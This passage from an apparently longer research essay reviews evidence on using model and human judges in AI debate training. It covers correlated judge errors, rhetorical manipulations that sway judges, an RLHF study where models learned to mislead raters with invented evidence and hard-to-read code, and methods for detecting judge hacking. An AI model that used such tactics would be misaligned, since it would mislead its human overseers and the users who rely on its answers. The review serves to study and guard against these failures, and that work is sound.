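independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a general test of judges. Three such judges are worth 3/2.12, or about 1.4 independent ones. On a set of safety preferences, which is closer to ethics, the result was again about 1.4, and the judges' average accuracy was only 71%, compared with 92% on the general test. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Adding weaker open models made the panel's errors more independent, but on the general test the larger panel's majority vote was still slightly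 less accurate than that of the three strong judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a human standard, which makes its result more relevant to moral questions. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and any departure from the majority of 100 people counted as an error. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, and the best single model did so 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they departed from the human majority in 9% of cases. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

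These tasks don't involve moral questions, and nobody has measured the same correlation for verdicts on moral debates. There is little reason to expect it to be lower, because the models that compared two kidney patients mostly differed from people in the same direction.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, the judge's biases and random noise. Adding a second judge helps average out the noise, but not a bias that both judges share. If both give the friend's ignorance of his policy more weight as an excuse than most people would, B will score higher with both by arguing that the friend didn't know, and their agreement will make the verdict look sounder than it is.

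## Experiments with human judges

Replacing a model judge with people would help only against tricks that people reject. To find out which tricks those are, researchers have to show people and models the same debates. The few experiments that have done this used factual questions, such as who committed a crime, so the experimenters knew which side was right.

### Tricks that moved model judges, tried on people

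The most direct test is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by a team at Brown University. It used four short detective stories with known culprits, including one about a diamond necklace that disappears at a cocktail party. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal, and neither could invent evidence.

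The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to include a manipulation and left the other side's speeches unchanged. They made two versions of each of four manipulations for each side, and kept one unmanipulated debate per story, for a total of 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate, named the culprit, and received a small bonus if they were correct.

The table shows how each manipulation would look in the argument over the friend's insurance claim. The last two columns show how many percentage points each one moved people towards the side that used it.

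| Manipulation | Example | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A adds another reason and spells out every point | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | A keeps returning to its opening description of the claim | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | "This constitutes a material misrepresentation" | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | "Either I report him or I approve of fraud" | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

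No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, but together they moved verdicts by 8.6 points (interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is hard to attribute to chance.

The 8.6 points are half the difference between two groups. People chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a manipulation and 49.7% when the second speaker did. In the unmanipulated debates they chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time, so manipulation didn't visibly help the first speaker. Only 72 people read the unmanipulated debates, and this result may be due to chance. Still, the study gives better evidence about the difference between the two groups than about what a manipulation adds to an honest speech.

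### What the screening hides

The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six model judges, so the tricks that worked on people had already worked on a model. The study therefore shows that models and people share some weaknesses, but it can't show how many are unique to either group. About five people read each of the 64 manipulated debates, too few to tell which ones fooled only models, and the screening would have excluded any debate that fooled people but no model.

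The paper lists every model's verdict. In total, the six models chose the manipulated side in 289 of 384 verdicts (75%), while people chose it 59% of the time. The screening guaranteed a high figure for the models, though they may also be easier to manipulate than people. The researchers had planned to compare people with models but dropped the analysis as less central.

None of the manipulations in two stories changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict. It accused the right person in all 17 versions of a story about a missing quarterback, and the innocent suspect in all 17 versions of a story about a briefcase.

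People and models leaned in opposite directions on the four unmanipulated debates, which didn't go through the screening for bias. People chose the first speaker's suspect in 51 of 72 verdicts, and models did so in 9 of 24. Both groups read the same debates, so the difficulty of the stories can't explain the difference. Four debates are very few, but the result hints that a model judge's position bias may differ from people's, even in direction.

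The paper also reports that people were more accurate when the true accusation came first (63%) than when it came second (41%), and attributes the difference to order. That interpretation is doubtful because the same side always spoke first within each story, so any comparison of orders also compared different stories. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the two stories where the true accusation came first, and 51% and 29% on the other two, which may just have been harder. Running each story in both orders would have shown whether order made a difference.

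### Whether people notice

People were poor at spotting the manipulations. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the type of manipulation.

Judges who correctly named the biased debater had sided with it less often than the other judges, 48% against 63%. Noticing a trick may protect people from it, or people may call a debater biased after deciding against it. The judges who named the biased debater correctly were no more accurate about the culprit, and neither experience judging debates nor familiarity with the particular bias reliably protected people. A developer who asks human auditors whether a debater is cheating will probably get unreliable answers.

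Only one side used the manipulation in each of these debates, but in training both sides would learn it. Carro and colleagues told debaters on both sides to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic, and people in their experiments still became more accurate after reading a debate. Rhetoric may do less damage when both sides use it, though the two sets of experiments involved different tasks and different kinds of rhetoric.

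### Debaters selected to persuade a model

The most encouraging result with human judges comes from an older paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Models debated questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. GPT-4 Turbo picked the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument (best-of-*n* selection).

Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 78% after hearing a single consultant and 60% with no help. The best model judge scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same conditions. Model judges became more accurate when the researchers used selection to make debaters more persuasive to models. They became less accurate when the researchers did the same with consultants, because the selection most helped consultants arguing for wrong answers.

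There is little evidence that selecting debaters for their success with a model judge also makes people more accurate. People were less accurate with two weaker debaters, but those debaters were different models and argued about different questions, so this result doesn't show that selection helped. Across a series of preliminary rounds, some with no selection and some with a good deal of it, human accuracy after a debate stayed between 86% and 92%, which suggests that selection did no visible harm to accuracy and perhaps didn't improve it much.

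Model judges had rated one of the two weaker debaters far above the other, by 139 Elo points, but human judges were about equally accurate with both. The researchers infer that people and models differ in what persuades them.

Their debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The result probably depends on having something to quote. In the insurance debate, debaters could document a few facts this way, such as the wording of the policy, but no quotation will settle whether loyalty to a friend outweighs a small fraud.

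### The same accuracy with different verdicts

COVID-19 is closer to a moral controversy because people have strong views about it. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as one about whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

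Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. A single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The danger of having no opponent was clearest when someone began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. In 140 such sessions, about half the people gave up the right answer.

GPT-4o judged the same debates and was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the human judges. This does not prove that it could replace them, because it gave the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9% of cases. Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time and make independent errors would agree in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, and the observed agreement was closer to that figure than to 100%.

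Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each person it was meant to imitate. These personas raised its accuracy after debates to between 77% and 79%, but its agreement with the people stayed at about 66%. That outcome is fine for factual questions, but on contested questions there is no accuracy to gain, and a developer can measure only agreement with people.

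### Raters misled by a trained model

None of these experiments trained the models that argued. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained theirs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, but without an opposing debater. They rewarded small models using a stand-in for human ratings, then asked people to check the answers. Readers had three minutes to check each answer about a story, and students had ten minutes for each programming problem.

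People approved the trained models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task and the reward, while correctness hardly changed. They also accepted more of the wrong answers, with the share rising from 41% to 65% under one reward for the story questions. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried.

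*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) disputes how much this shows about ordinary training. It examines the code for the story questions and finds that the model that gave the reward never received the story, while the model in training received only the beginning. In about 87% of cases, that beginning didn't contain enough to answer the question. The model therefore had little to learn except how to sound right, because it usually couldn't find the right answer and got no extra reward for giving it.

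Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a newer model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also didn't appear when they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human ratings, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

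The critique is convincing for ordinary training. It matters less for contested moral questions, where the reward cannot depend on a correct answer that the judge has looked up. Unlike a judge of the story questions, a judge of the insurance debate sees the whole case, but it still has to reward whichever argument seems better. The people in the original study were in fact misled more often, and the dispute is over what kind of training produces a model that misleads people in this way.

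### How stable a human moral verdict is

So far people have served as the standard for model judges, but their own moral verdicts also change for reasons that shouldn't matter. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave people pairs of similar dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, people judged whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, in one case by diverting a runaway vehicle and in the other by pushing someone into its path. The order changed the verdicts of professional philosophers about as much as anyone else's.

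In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to wait and think about other ways of describing the case before answering. This didn't shrink the effect of order, which was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the question. Time to reflect therefore doesn't guarantee a considered human verdict. A developer who collects verdicts on moral debates should vary the order of the cases as well as the order of the speakers.

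Conversation with a model can move people further. In Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o. For some it always reasoned from moral rules, and for others it always reasoned from consequences. The researchers measured each person's leaning towards rules and towards consequences separately, with a method that compares two kinds of dilemma. Let *c* be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the act does little good, and *i* the share rejected when it does a lot of good. Then

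leaning towards consequences: *U* = *c* − *i*

leaning towards rules: *D* = *i* / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects 90% of harmful acts that do little good and 40% of those that do a lot of good has *U* = 0.5 and *D* = 0.8. This person both cares about results and strongly resists causing harm, which a single score would not show.

People moved towards the outlook of the model they had talked to. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and 1.0 in their leaning towards consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.5 and 0.7. Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have been repeating answers they remembered.

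In a second experiment with 274 Americans, conversations with the rule-based model also affected participants' views on topics the conversations had not covered. The conversations strengthened participants' leaning towards rules, which made them less willing to vote for new policies on issues such as abortion, vaccination and organ donation. The model that reasoned from consequences had no such effect on support for the policies.

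Someone persuaded into a moral verdict may later disown it. Lyu and colleagues found little sign of that, since most of the change was still there after two weeks, and they take this as evidence that people had internalised the arguments. But people can hold a view for two weeks without endorsing how they came to it. Suppose B uses an invented statistic about how rarely insurers lose money on phones to persuade me not to report my friend. I might keep that view for months and drop it the day I learn that B made the number up. To measure this, researchers would have to go back to the same people, show them the best reply or point out the trick, and ask for their verdict again.

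Participants in these conversations heard only one moral outlook, as they would from a consultant, so a debate might sway them less. Users of a trained proposer will usually hear one side too, because they see only its first answer. If they adopt its leanings, later human panels could agree with the model judge more than earlier ones did, even if the judge had not improved.

### Testing a judge against a panel

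People can't give the thousands of verdicts that training needs, but a small panel can check the model judge. The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror published in 2025, is one statistical method for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators.

Suppose three people and the model judge each read the same 100 debates. The test sets aside one person, Ann, and compares how well she and the model agree with the other two on each debate. Say the model does better on 12 debates, Ann does better on 18, and they tie on 70, which puts the model 6 percentage points behind. Because the model is cheaper than a human judge, the developer allows it to trail by a margin chosen in advance. The model counts as beating Ann if the data rule out a deficit larger than that margin. They do for a margin of 20 points but not for 10, because 100 debates leave too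 much uncertainty. The test repeats this for each person, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

This test works well when people mostly agree, but it can be far too easy to pass on a contested question. If the three readers each vote at random, Ann agrees with each of the others half the time. A judge that votes to report the friend in every debate also agrees with them half the time, so it does as well as Ann and passes with enough debates. Yet it would teach a proposer to recommend reporting regardless of the arguments. A developer should therefore also compare how often the judge and the panel pick each side.

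Passing the test also shows only that the judge is reliable on the debates in that test. The debaters' style changes during training, so the panel has to read new debates from later *checkpoints* (saved copies of the model).

### How many verdicts a check needs

At each checkpoint, the developer can measure how often people choose the trained debater over a fixed opponent. Suppose the true rate rises from 50% to 60% between two checkpoints. The number of human verdicts needed at each is

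*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise that is really there. With 0.5 and 0.6 this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 verdicts at each checkpoint and 770 in all. The Brown team paid $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes. At that rate, and with one verdict per session, the check would cost around $3,500 plus fees, which is little beside the cost of most training runs.

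The number of verdicts needed depends heavily on the size of the rise to be detected. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 verdicts at each checkpoint, while a rise from 50% to 80% takes only 36. No single manipulation in the detective study reached significance because, by the same formula, detecting an effect of the size the team found would have taken about 250 readers per manipulation, and each had about 75.

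The developer can save most of this work by using the debater's own untrained version as the fixed opponent. Two identical debaters who argue each side equally often must each win half the time, so the developer doesn't have to measure the starting win rate. A single sample of 194 verdicts is then enough to tell a 60% win rate from a 50% one.

These numbers assume that the verdicts are independent, which they aren't if several people read the same debate. The formula for panels of correlated model judges applies to people too. With ten readers per debate and a correlation of 0.2 between their verdicts, the developer needs 2.8 times as many verdicts, or 1,078 instead of 385. Fewer verdicts are needed if each person reads a different debate. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. Ten separate checks at the 5% level have a 40% chance of raising at least one, and holding the total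 risk near 5% takes about 650 verdicts at each checkpoint.

The sign of judge hacking, a win rate that rises more with the model judge than with people, can be easier to detect. In the earlier example, the debater's win rate rose from 50% to 80% with the model judge and from 50% to 55% with a human panel. The model judge's verdicts cost so little that the developer can measure both of its win rates almost exactly. With 100 people at each checkpoint, the rise with human judges is between −9 and 19 points. That range rules out a rise as large as the model judge's 30 points, though it doesn't show whether the win rate with people changed at all.

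The gap between model and human win rates shows only how much more a manipulation sways models than people. In the detective debates, models chose the manipulated side 75% of the time and people 59%. If a debater learned those manipulations and raised its win rates from 50% to the same figures, the check would flag the 16-point gap but count the 9-point rise among people as better arguing. To detect manipulation that also sways people, a developer could use the Brown team's design. When a trained debater picks up a new habit, such as legal jargon, someone can write a version of the speech without it and show the two versions to different people. Detecting a change from 50% to 59% would take about 480 readers for each version, and someone would first have to notice the habit.
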